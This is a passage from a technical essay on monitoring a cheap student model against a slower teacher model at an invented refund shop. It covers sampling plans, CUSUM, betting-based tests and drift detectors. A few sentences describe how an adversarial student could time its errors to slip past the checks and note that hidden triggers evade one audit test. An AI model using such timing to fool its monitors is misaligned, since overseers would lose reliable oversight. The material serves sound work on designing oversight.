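The last column peaks at about 1.5%. A better student makes fewer errors, and a worse one spends so much time under full checking that the teacher corrects most of its errors. Quality engineers call this peak the average outgoing quality limit.

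Dodge used the limit to choose $i$, but he needed a second condition to choose $f$. He required that if the defect rate jumps to some unacceptable value $p_r$, the chance of finding nothing in the next $N$ items stays below a small number $\alpha$:

$$(1-fp_r)^N\le\alpha$$

The shop needs $f\approx1.5\%$ to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement within 2,000 requests, about a quarter of an hour, after the disagreement rate jumps to 10%. To also leave at most 2% of decisions uncorrected, it needs $i\approx115$.

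### When the disagreement rate isn't steady

These formulas assume statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a defect, with every item independent of the others. Audits are needed because that probability may change, so the assumption may not hold.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still has a limit without statistical control, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

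$$\frac{1/f-1}{1/f+i}$$

For $f=5\%$ and $i=100$ this is 15.8%, more than ten times the limit for a steady process. An adversary who controls the student and knows whether checking is full or sampled could reach it by making 100 decisions that agree with the teacher during full checking, then only disagreements once sampling starts. On average, the first disagreement the teacher catches is the twentieth, so 19 of every 120 decisions remain uncorrected.

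Critics call this hardly realistic. If full checking slowed the shop's replies enough for fraudsters to notice, though, they might come closer to it than a machine tool would. Hryniewicz prefers a measure from 1964 that assumes the defect rate jumps suddenly from acceptable to unacceptable. The measure is the largest expected number of uncorrected defects beyond what the steady limit allows. It is about 17 for the plan above, and about 87 if $f$ is 1%.

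In 1945, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published a different plan, whose limit holds even against the demon. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a version that divides the stream into lots. The shop could use lots of 10,000 requests, each split into 100 segments of 100. The teacher checks one random request per segment, and if it finds a third disagreement, it checks every request in the lot's remaining segments. A random check finds on average one in a hundred of a segment's disagreements, so for each one found, an average of 99 are missed. Because the random checks find at most three per lot, the average left uncorrected is at most 297 in 10,000, or 2.97%, whatever the pattern of errors.

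That guarantee requires running the teacher even when nothing is wrong. At a steady 2% disagreement rate, the teacher would check about 11.5% of requests, and at 5% about 44%. Girshick also notes that the demon can still bunch the bad items together, so some stretches may be very poor even if the average holds.

### When the teacher can't check everything

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling of a Stream* (2011), an industrial standard based on an older military one, lists conditions for using Dodge's plan. Inspection must be fairly quick and easy, the process must be capable of stable quality, and enough people and equipment must be nearby to start inspecting every item quickly. When inspectors find a defect, the factory holds back the flow of goods until they are ready.

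The refund shop fails the staffing condition because its teacher can handle only 40,000 requests a day. With $f=1\%$ and $i=100$, Dodge's plan would need about 14,200 teacher runs a day at 2% disagreement, 35,000 at 3% and 75,000 at 4%. Customers can wait a little for a refund, so the shop could hold requests while the teacher catches up. But above about 3.2% disagreement the backlog would grow every day, so the plan would fail just past the certificate's 3% limit, where the shop most needs it.

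It would also return to full checking too often. Hryniewicz calls the return to full checking after a single defect the plan's weakest point. At 2% disagreement, the shop would switch to full checking about 38 times a day even though nothing had changed. A later version, CSP-2, ignores a lone defect and returns to full checking only if a second one follows within a set number of samples, usually $i$. That hardly helps here, because these plans suit processes in which even one defect is unexpected, and in this shop a second disagreement would follow within 100 audits 87% of the time.

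A varying rate also distorts the raw audit results. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher on 1% of decisions half the time and on 5% the other half, in long stretches. Under the plan in the table, the teacher checks about 13% of decisions in good stretches and 90% in bad ones, so 4.5% of audited decisions are disagreements, although the true average is 3%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this too.

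### Doubling and halving the interval

Mullapudi, Chen and colleagues (2018) developed a gentler way to adjust the checking rate for video. In *Online Model Distillation for Efficient Video Inference*, they trained a small student while it processed a live stream, labelling each pixel as part of a person, a car, an animal or the background. The teacher, Mask R-CNN, takes 300 milliseconds per frame and the student takes 7.

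At first, the teacher runs on one frame in every 8. The system compares the two models' labels by mean intersection over union, which divides the area that both models label as a given kind of object by the area that either does, then averages the result over all kinds of object. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the system trains the student on that frame, with at most eight updates. If the student then meets the threshold, the interval to the next teacher run doubles, up to a maximum of 64 frames. Otherwise, the interval halves, down to a minimum of 8.

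Running the teacher every 8 frames takes an average of 37.5 milliseconds per frame, and running it every 64 frames takes under 5. On 30 half-hour videos, the students closely approximated the teacher in a seventh to a seventeenth of its running time, including on streams whose content kept changing.

Chung, Kim and Moon (2020), in *ShadowTutor*, split the work between a phone, which runs the student, and a server, which runs the teacher. They replaced doubling and halving with a proportional rule. If $m$ is the student's score after training and $T$ the threshold, the next interval is the present one multiplied by

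$$r=\begin{cases} m/T & \text{if } m<T\\[4pt] \dfrac{m-2T+1}{1-T} & \text{if } m\ge T\end{cases}$$

A perfect score doubles the interval, and a score exactly at the threshold leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.9 lengthens the interval by half, while 0.79 shortens it by about 1%. The interval stays between a minimum and a maximum. Compared with sending every frame to the server, the system cut data transfer by 95% on average and processed more than three times as many frames per second.

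Both systems are designed to keep a student useful, and an auditor can't copy them directly. They set the interval from the student's score on a frame it has just been trained on. A student could fail on every frame the teacher checks, learn each one quickly and still be given longer intervals. An audit has to use the student's original decision, made before it trains on the frame. Its checks also have to be unpredictable, but these systems schedule them in advance. At 25 frames a second, 64 frames last about 2.6 seconds, and the teacher may miss something that appears and vanishes within that time.

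### Deciding when to buy labels

Video systems check the student against its teacher every few seconds. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) covers models that run much longer between checks and need an expert, such as a human moderator, to label each checked case. For the refund shop, the expert would be the teacher, and accuracy would mean agreement with it.

MLDemon starts from a fixed cycle in which it collects a batch of labels, estimates the accuracy, waits and repeats. It also uses a detector that measures, without labels, how much recent inputs differ from earlier ones. After each batch, it compares the detector's signal with the measured change in accuracy and fits a straight line to all such pairs so far. At the end of each waiting period, it calculates how likely the accuracy is to be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the last estimate. The calculation uses the age of the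 labels and, if the line has predicted well, the detector's signal. If that probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$, MLDemon waits one more step and calculates again. Otherwise it collects a new batch.

The theory depends on a limit $\Delta$ to how much the data can change from one step to the next, which also limits the change in accuracy:

$$|\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}|\le\Delta$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the accuracy at step $t$. Under this assumption, an old estimate becomes less reliable at a known rate. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some limit, they can wait longer between checks when accuracy is well above it. For instance, if the shop's agreement is 98%, its limit is 97%, and agreement can fall by at most 0.1 points a day, it can't fall below the limit for ten days.

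Halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many labels per step. An estimate within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels and stays good for about $\varepsilon/\Delta$ steps, so the labels needed per step grow as $\Delta/\varepsilon^3$. Ginart and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor. The fixed cycle is just as good in that case, while a method that requests labels only when the detector signals a change has no useful guarantee.

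They tested the three methods on 7,300 emails from a real inbox, 45,000 Australian weather records and 40,000 face photographs. To achieve the same average error, MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than the fixed cycle and around a third fewer than the detector-only method. The saving depended on how well the detector predicted accuracy. On the weather records, the detector did this too poorly for MLDemon to wait longer between checks, so the method behaved like the fixed cycle. In the face photographs, the researchers gradually increased the share of people wearing masks and then raised it sharply. The detector-only method missed the early decline in accuracy and requested labels only near the sharp increase.

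A 40% reduction would mean 800 fewer teacher runs a day for the shop. But Ginart and colleagues assume an expert who answers immediately and is always right, whereas the shop's teacher is slow and sometimes gives inconsistent answers. Their limit on sudden change, $\Delta$, is a bigger problem, because the one-line edit to the shift-filling teacher's instructions, described earlier, reversed most of its decisions at once, which is more than any realistic $\Delta$ allows.

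Trusting the detector too much is also risky. Ginart and colleagues show that MLDemon may in some cases permanently stop requesting labels if the operator sets the initial trust in the detector high enough, which they call dangerous.

### What a good record can cost

Rules that lower the checking rate after a good record are slowest to detect an abrupt change after a long quiet period, because the rate is then at its lowest. Suppose the shop has lowered its rate from 1% to 0.1%, or from 2,000 audits a day to 200, when disagreement jumps from 2% to 10%. It investigates after 20 disagreements in 200 audits, where it would normally expect four. At 2,000 audits a day, 200 audits take 2.4 hours, during which the jump causes about 1,600 extra disagreements. At 200 a day, they take a whole day, and the jump causes about 16,000.

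If such a jump happens once every hundred days, the lower rate saves about 180,000 teacher runs between jumps and lets through 14,400 more disagreements. At the prices Wang reported for the shift-filling teacher, those runs would cost between about $340 and $1,400. If each extra disagreement takes an employee only one minute to fix, fixing them all takes 240 hours. Lowering the rate makes sense only if teacher runs are far more expensive than this, or if the teacher is needed for other work that can't wait.

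Raising the rate step by step doesn't solve the problem. If the shop starts at 200 audits a day and doubles its rate after each bad batch of 100 audits, the first four batches take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 hours, so nearly a day passes before the rate is back above 1%. Hryniewicz describes the same difficulty in factory plans with several sampling rates. In the original 1955 version, a defect moves inspection up one level, while a 1957 version returns to full checking immediately. For the refund shop, raising the rate in one jump and lowering it slowly is safer.

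A good record can delay an alarm even when the audit rate is fixed. Girshick warns of this in plans that compare the running total of defects with a rising line. Suppose the shop sounds an alarm when total disagreements exceed 20 plus 3% of all audits so far. If the disagreement rate jumps to 6% on the first day, the alarm comes after about 670 audits, or 8 hours. But after four weeks at 2%, the total is 580 below the line, and the same jump takes almost ten days to detect.

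Girshick's remedy is a second line below the alarm line. When the total falls to the lower line, it resets to zero, so old successes can't build up. With a lower line 20 disagreements below 3% of audits, the total can never be more than 40 below the alarm line, and the alarm comes within about 16 hours on average. He also suggests two sampling rates, one strict and one reduced, for processes that alternate between good and bad periods.

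### A minimum rate and forced increases

The shop can set its minimum checking rate by how much damage it can accept. If it can tolerate about 100 cases of a new fault before the teacher checks one, the minimum is 1%. Dodge's condition for $f$ gives a minimum based on time instead. The minimum should apply at all times, because some changes, such as an outside provider updating the teacher, come without notice.

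When the shop knows about a change, it should raise the audit rate without waiting for disagreements to appear. ASTM requires a return to full inspection after an innovation in the process, a significant change of materials, a strike, retooling beyond routine adjustment, or an interruption of more than three operating days. The shop's equivalents are a new model, new instructions, a new input format or an unusual change in traffic. The software that releases such a change should raise the rate automatically, since busy engineers may forget.

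The rates might look like this:

| Situation | Share audited | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | 1% | Until something changes |
| Six or more disagreements in a batch of 100 audits | 10% | One hour |
| New student, teacher, instructions, policy or input format | 10%, then 3% | One day, then six days |
| Sudden change in traffic, such as a storm or a new product | 10%, then 3% | One day, then six days |
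| Return after more than three days out of service | 10%, then 3% | One day, then six days |

At 10%, the teacher makes 20,000 checks a day and has half its capacity left for other work. It can collect the 2,105 comparisons that the basic certification test needs in about two and a half hours, although they would cover only that part of the day. The full week gives 56,000 comparisons, as many as the original certificate used. A new student still needs its own certificate before release, so the higher rate is an extra precaution during its early use.

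The second row will sometimes apply by chance. At a steady 2% disagreement rate, a batch of 100 has six or more disagreements about 1.5% of the time, or about once every three days at 20 batches a day. The shop then runs the teacher about 750 extra times, which is few enough to tolerate. If the disagreement rate really has risen to 10%, a full batch will have six or more disagreements about 94% of the time.

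Standards make it harder to lower the rate than to raise it. Under ASTM's version of Dodge's plan, a factory may raise $f$ during a sampling period. To lower it, the factory must first complete a period of full inspection with a longer run of clean items. A similar rule for the shop would end the 10% or 3% period only if the results were good enough.

The most serious errors need separate treatment. ASTM doesn't allow its reduced-rate plan for critical defects, those likely to make a product dangerous or useless for its main purpose. The shop should likewise keep checking every approval above $5,000, however good the student's record. *MIL-STD-1916*, a United States military standard, adds that if sampling finds a critical defect, the inspectors must go through everything made since the last good item they checked. At a 1% rate, that would be about 100 decisions for the shop. The teacher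 could re-check them in a few minutes because the shop's log holds their inputs.

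## Telling drift from chance

An obvious way for the invented refund shop to spot drift is a significance test every evening on the day's 2,000 audits, with an alarm if so high a count of disagreements would occur less than 5% of the time at the 2% rate measured at release. But the false alarms add up. Over thirty independent days, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%$$

so the shop would get one in most months.

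Checking more often makes this worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) show this with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated a lower bound on an average, designed to be too high at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%.

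If the shop wants at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it could divide that 5% among the days, but the daily shares have to keep shrinking. If the share for day $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the thirtieth day gets about 0.003%.

The stricter daily threshold of 60 disagreements works acceptably for the desk as a whole, since a jump to 5% produces about 100 a day. A daily threshold works badly on a slice with 20 audits a day. Three disagreements in one day occur there by chance two or three times a year, so the threshold would have to be four. If the slice's rate rises from 2% to 5%, a day with four or more occurs only about once every 63 days, and the shop discards each day's evidence in the meantime.

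### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test, now called CUSUM, that carries evidence over from one audit to the next. It needs a normal rate, here 2%, and a raised rate worth catching, here 5%. Each audit's score is the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at the raised rate:

$$z=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{0.05}{0.02}\approx 0.916 & \text{if the models disagree}\\[8pt] \ln\dfrac{0.95}{0.98}\approx -0.031 & \text{if they agree}\end{cases}$$

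The shop adds up the scores but never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+z_n)$$

The alarm goes off when the sum $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. One disagreement raises the sum from zero to 0.916, and about 30 agreements bring it back to zero. At a 2% disagreement rate, disagreements occur every 50 audits on average, so the sum usually returns to zero between them. At 5%, they occur every 20 audits on average, and the sum has a net gain of about 0.33 per disagreement.

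The average number of audits before a false alarm is at least $e^h$, a bound that *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives. The shop makes 730,000 audits a year, so a threshold of $\ln 730{,}000\approx13.5$ guarantees at most one false alarm a year on average. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per audit at the new rate, which is the KL divergence between the two rates:

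$$\frac{13.5}{0.05\times0.916-0.95\times0.031}\approx 830\text{ audits}$$

At 2,000 audits a day, that takes ten hours. In that time the student makes about 83,000 decisions, of which about 2,500 are extra disagreements with the teacher. The ten-hour figure assumes the teacher audits throughout the day. If the shop instead draws its sample at midnight, it has no audit results until then.

The same threshold gives different delays for other rises:

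| New disagreement rate | Audits before the alarm | Time | Extra disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,980 | 24 hours | 4,000 |
| 5% | 830 | 10 hours | 2,500 |
| 10% | 210 | 2.5 hours | 1,700 |

Below about 3.3% the sum falls on average, and only a run of bad luck takes it to the threshold.

On the slice with 20 audits a day, 830 audits take about 41 days. But this slice has only 7,300 audits a year, so if the shop accepts one false alarm a year from this slice alone, the threshold can fall to $\ln 7{,}300\approx8.9$ and the delay to about 27 days. That is less than half the time it takes to see a day with four disagreements.

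*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) recounts Moustakides's 1986 proof that, when both rates are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms. This depends on setting the right threshold, and 13.5 is too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, warn that a threshold set by the simple bound may be very conservative for CUSUM. For the refund desk, a closer approximation puts the average gap between false alarms at that threshold at about 80 million audits, or 110 years. A threshold near 8.8 would give about one false alarm a year and cut the delay to some 500 audits, or six hours. The shop should confirm this by simulation before lowering the threshold, because the closer approximation assumes independent audits and a rate of exactly 2%.

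If the rate settles at exactly 3%, which the certificate allows, even the high threshold produces an unwanted alarm about every ten days. To make these alarms rarer, the shop can compare 5% with 3% instead of 2%. A disagreement then adds 0.511 and an agreement subtracts 0.021. The guarantee of at most one false alarm a year now covers any rate up to 3%, but the delay in detecting a 5% rate grows to about 2,350 audits, or 28 hours.

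### A bet against the certificate

The revised scores have another interpretation, which leads to tests with stronger guarantees. Imagine a bettor who thinks that the student has broken its 3% limit. She starts with $1 and, before each audit, stakes part of her money on a disagreement, at odds that would be fair if the true rate were exactly 3%. Let $d_i$ be 1 if audit $i$ finds a disagreement and 0 if it doesn't. After $n$ audits her wealth is

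$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(d_i-0.03)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the stake. She may choose it from past results but not from the result she is betting on. With $\lambda_i\approx0.69$, a disagreement multiplies her wealth by 1.667 and an agreement by 0.979. The logarithms of these factors are the 0.511 and −0.021 above.

At a rate of 3% the average factor is exactly 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. No staking plan can make money on average from such a game. Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms:

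$$P\left(W_n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}\text{ for some }n\right)\le\alpha$$

For $\alpha=5\%$, the alarm sounds when her wealth reaches $20. Suppose she stops as soon as she has $20. Her average wealth when she stops can't exceed the $1 she brought, so at most one bettor in twenty can ever reach $20. This bound holds however often the shop looks, even if it looks more often after a bad morning. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

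The audits don't have to be independent, and the chance of a disagreement can vary, as long as it never exceeds 3% given everything the shop has seen so far. If the student already disagrees 5% of the time at release, her wealth reaches $20 after about 520 audits, or six hours.

### Confidence sequences for harmful shifts

Most managers would be puzzled by a dashboard that shows only a bettor's wealth. It can instead show a confidence sequence, a series of ranges updated after each audit. With probability 95%, every range in the series contains the true rate, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that coverage only for a single look. The ranges are wider as a result. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses a formula that, for normally distributed data with a known spread, gives a range about twice as wide as the ordinary interval after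 2,000 observations.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these sequences to warn only of harmful shifts. Many detectors sound whenever the inputs change, and a good model may handle the new inputs perfectly well. Their method tracks a loss, which for the shop is the disagreement rate. From test data gathered before release it calculates an upper bound $U$ on the normal loss. After release it updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average loss so far, and it raises an alarm when

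$$L_t>U+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error chances of the two bounds. The shop's September test gave an upper bound of 2.1%, so a tolerance of 0.9 points puts the alarm at the certificate's 3%. The only requirement on the loss is that it stay within fixed limits, and the true answers may arrive late or in batches, which suits a slow teacher.

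Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones with the alarm's tolerance set at 10%. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digit within the frame consistently set off the alarm. That shift looks like the mildest distortion to a person, so an auditor guessing from the inputs would probably have misjudged which one was harmful. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

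### Why a long good record slows the alarm

The bettor's test and the confidence sequence both start at release, so a long good record delays their alarms, as it did with Girshick's running total. Suppose the student disagrees 2% of the time for four weeks and then jumps to 5%. The average since release takes another 14 days to reach 3%, and the lower bound passes 3% even later. If the jump comes after a year at 2%, the average takes about half a year to reach 3%, and the lower bound again takes longer.

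The bettor does even worse. After four weeks of losing bets, her dollar has shrunk by a factor of about $e^{571}$, and at a 5% disagreement rate she needs about 50 days to recover the loss and reach $20. Shekhar and Ramdas analyse a test that looks for any change by checking whether the latest range still overlaps all earlier ones. Its delay is better, growing roughly with the square root of the time before the change, but it still has no upper limit.

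Starting new bettors over time solves the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that Gary Lorden published in 1971. It starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any test rejects. If each test has a false-alarm chance of at most $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ observations.

Shin and colleagues build general detectors on this idea. Let $L_n$ be the factor by which the $n$-th audit multiplies a bettor's wealth. With a new bettor arriving before every audit, the shop can track the wealth of the richest one,

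$$M_n=L_n\cdot\max(M_{n-1},\,1)$$

which is CUSUM again, since having less than $1 is a reason to give way to a newcomer. Or it can track everyone's combined wealth:

$$M_n=L_n\cdot(M_{n-1}+1)$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. If the student keeps within its limit, the combined wealth after $n$ audits is on average at most $n$ dollars, because each of the $n$ bettors started with one dollar. With a threshold of $730,000, the first false alarm therefore comes on average no sooner than the 730,000th audit. The combined wealth always reaches that threshold at least as early as the richest bettor's wealth does, so Shin and colleagues recommend this procedure when the operator can't calculate a tighter threshold for CUSUM.

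They tested their approach on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, by trying to detect when its average margin rose from −1 point or worse to above +1. The scores don't follow a convenient distribution, so they assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points. They allowed one false alarm per 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team.

A guarantee of one false alarm a year on average is weaker than a 5% chance of ever having one. The shop can have the stronger guarantee if later bettors start with smaller and smaller stakes that add up to at most $1, but then drift takes longer to detect the later it starts. If the $k$-th bettor brings $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ dollars, a jump to 5% after a year takes about 5,300 audits to detect, or 2.7 days. That is much shorter than half a year, but more than twice the 28 hours it takes if the shop accepts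 an occasional false alarm. One false alarm a year seems the better choice for a desk that runs for years and can investigate an alarm in an afternoon.

Both kinds of restart require a known normal rate. Shekhar and Ramdas remove this requirement with a second confidence sequence, which starts at the latest observation and works backwards. After a change, the forward ranges settle around the old average while the backward ranges settle around the new one, and the alarm sounds when the two no longer overlap. If each sequence fails with probability at most $\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/(2\alpha)-3/2$ observations, and the detection delay no longer depends on how long the good period lasted. The point where the two sequences differ most also estimates when the change began. In one simulated run, an average moved by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, and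 the alarm came at observation 1,264.

In simulations, the delay in detecting a change grew with the inverse square of the change's size. Halving the change roughly quadruples the delay, and no choice of detector can avoid this for small changes.

### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to a model that its developers keep updating. They send each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and a separate program scores both replies for some behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. If $b_t$ and $b_t'$ are the scores of the baseline and current models, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

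$$S_t=\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b_t')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\phi_{t-1}$ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. Its outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the factor can't go negative. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the two models' scores that the auditor will accept. This difference is measured as the largest gap in average $\phi$ that any network of this kind can produce between the two sets of scores. If the true gap is no more than $\varepsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1+\varepsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\varepsilon$. The game is then fair or losing, so Ville's inequality applies.

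They first set the tolerance to zero and the false-alarm limit to 5%. They took three open language models of seven or eight billion parameters and removed their safety training step by step, saving ten versions of each. The test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 samples, and needed fewer samples for the more altered ones. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

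A tolerance of zero is too strict for most audits, so Richter and colleagues tested a range of tolerances. They trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks and tested for a rise in toxicity. The tolerances were between 0.0038, the gap produced by changing only the model's sampling settings, and 0.076, the gap to a version trained to refuse less. At the low end, the test detected all five models every time. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each model's true gap. For one model whose gap was within the tolerance, 3 of 24 runs at two settings still gave an alarm, which can happen by chance.

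The most toxic of the five models was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than the model trained to refuse less, which is a good reason to re-test after an update that seems harmless.

For translation, the tolerance was set to 0.0072, the gap produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. Switching from Llama 3 to a multilingual model then raised the average score on a standard measure of translation quality from 0.168 to 0.297. The test detected the switch in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

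This test compares distributions of scores, not individual decisions, so an agreement audit can't use it unchanged. Suppose that, in 2,000 refund requests, the student refuses 100 that the teacher approves and approves 100 that the teacher refuses. Both models approve the same number of requests, so the student would pass the test even though the two disagree on 10% of requests. The shop could instead score each decision by whether it matches the teacher's, then use the test to compare the certified student's scores with its replacement's. Richter and colleagues also say that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

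### Few teacher runs, many predictions

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) lets the bettor use easily obtained predictions for the 99% of decisions that the shop doesn't audit. An e-value, such as the bettor's wealth, is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong.

Let $e(d)$ be the factor for result $d$, let $\mu$ be a prediction of that result from the request alone, and let $\pi$ be the audit probability. After each decision, the wealth is multiplied by

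$$\begin{cases}e(\mu) & \text{without an audit}\\[4pt] \dfrac{e(d)-(1-\pi)\,e(\mu)}{\pi} & \text{with an audit}\end{cases}$$

This equals $e(d)$ on average over the random choice of audits, so a poor predictor can't produce extra false alarms. It applies the correction from active statistical inference to a bet, so the shop can again retrain the predictor and adjust the audit probabilities as it goes.

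The wealth must never go negative, and this sets a lower limit on the audit probability. If the factors lie between $a$ and $b$, the worst case is an audit that gives $a$ after a prediction that gave $b$. The numerator is then $a-(1-\pi)b$, so the shop needs

$$\pi\ge1-\frac{a}{b}$$

With the earlier factors of 0.979 and 1.667, that would require auditing at least 41% of decisions. To audit only 1%, the bettor has to stake much less on each decision, so that a disagreement multiplies her wealth by at most 1.0098 and an agreement by 0.9997. She now bets on 200,000 decisions a day, which helps make up for the smaller stakes. If the predictor forecasts agreement every time, one audited disagreement still doubles her wealth, and she does about as well as she would by betting on the audits alone.

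Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts the type of forest covering a piece of land. They collected the true answer for only 0.5% of cases and gradually corrupted the answers to imitate drift. Both prediction-powered versions raised the alarm far sooner than a test that used only the true answers. A test that treated the predictions as true answers raised it even sooner, but before the error rate had passed the limit. With uncorrupted data, none of the tests raised an alarm. In a related experiment with an abrupt change, the prediction-powered detector found the change, but the one without predictions missed it.

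Later results are less dramatic. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add predictions to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Their monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. In an image task with slowly increasing noise, the average error passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with predictions and 800 without, so predictions cut the delay by about a fifth. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. In a question-answering task where the prompts suddenly became harder, the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without, which cut the delay by about an eighth. Better predictors shortened the delay. These results allowed a total false-alarm chance of 25%, which is generous.

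The refund desk would probably gain even less, because its disagreements are hard to predict. If the shop had a model that could spot most of them with little compute, it would already be using that model to fix them.

### Abrupt, gradual and brief changes

The delays calculated so far assume a sudden, lasting jump, such as one after a new software release. CUSUM suits this case because the shop can choose in advance which raised rate to test for, and all the evidence after the jump points the same way.

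Gradual drift is harder to detect. If the disagreement rate climbs from 2% by 0.1 percentage points a day, it reaches 3% on the tenth day, and the first CUSUM above, with its threshold of 13.5, typically raises an alarm a few days later. A test that compares each day only with the day before might never raise one, because the expected difference is just two disagreements in 2,000. The baseline must therefore stay fixed at the certified rate.

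A brief fault isn't strictly drift, since the disagreement rate recovers by itself. If a broken order database causes 30% disagreement for two hours, CUSUM detects it after about 53 audits, or 40 minutes. But two hours at 5% raise the sum by less than 3, and it then falls back without triggering an alarm. A test based on the average since release would miss both faults. Zhang and colleagues accept such misses because their method is meant to detect lasting deterioration rather than momentary violations.

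Window-based detectors discard old results, which helps when nobody knows how fast the rate will change. A short fixed window reacts quickly but gives noisy estimates, and a long one does the reverse. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, avoid fixing the length with ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the rate is steady and shrinks after a change. The operator doesn't have to specify a normal or raised rate, and the average of the remaining results estimates the current rate.

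ADWIN's false-alarm guarantee is weak because it limits the chance of a false alarm at each step rather than over the whole run. Menelaus, a software library that includes ADWIN, sets this limit to 0.002 by default. At 2,000 audits a day, that would permit up to four false alarms a day on average. The real number should be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't establish that. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) find that current drift detectors miss few changes but still tend to raise many false alarms. ADWIN also reacts to improvements, and once it has dropped the old results, it uses the new rate as its baseline, even if that rate is 4%. The shop can use ADWIN to estimate the current rate, but it needs a separate test against the fixed 3% limit before an alarm can affect the certificate.

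The table compares the methods for a jump from 2% to 5% at the invented refund desk, with 2,000 uniformly sampled audits a day. With weighted audits, each test would need the inverse-probability correction, and the delays would change.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | 5% each day, 79% over thirty days | That evening or the next |
| CUSUM, 5% against 2%, threshold 13.5 | At most one a year on average while the rate is 2% | 830 audits, 10 hours |
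| CUSUM or combined wealth, 5% against 3% | At most one a year on average while the rate is 3% or less | About 2,350 audits, 28 hours, for CUSUM; no later for combined wealth |
| One bettor since release | 5% chance of ever having one | 520 audits if the fault is there at release; 50 days after four good weeks |
| New bettors with shrinking stakes | 5% chance of ever having one | 5,300 audits, 2.7 days, after a good year |
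| Average since release (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Chosen chance of ever having one | More than 14 days after four good weeks |
| Forward and backward sequences (Shekhar and Ramdas) | Chosen average time between them | Doesn't grow with the length of the good period |
| Score comparison (Richter and colleagues) | 5% chance of ever having one | 100 to 2,000 prompts in their experiments; can miss individual disagreements |
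| Prediction-powered bets (Csillag and colleagues) | Same as the bet they extend | Shorter if the predictions are good |
| ADWIN | Chosen chance at each step | Depends on the setting and the length of the window |

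## Warnings that need no teacher run

All the drift tests described above have to wait for the teacher's re-checks, which cover only 2,000 of the day's 200,000 decisions in the invented refund shop. But the shop's log holds every request and decision, and it can also store the student's confidence and the intermediate values its network computed. Software can monitor all of this with very little computation. None of these signals measures disagreement between the student and the teacher, but any of them may change when disagreement rises.

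### Four signals on every decision

The shop can compare incoming requests with those in its certification sample, for instance by topic, length or language. A surge in requests about cancelled events would show up within minutes. The comparison will miss a change in the teacher, such as a new refund policy, because this changes the teacher's decisions but not the requests. It can also raise alarms about harmless shifts, as the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes.

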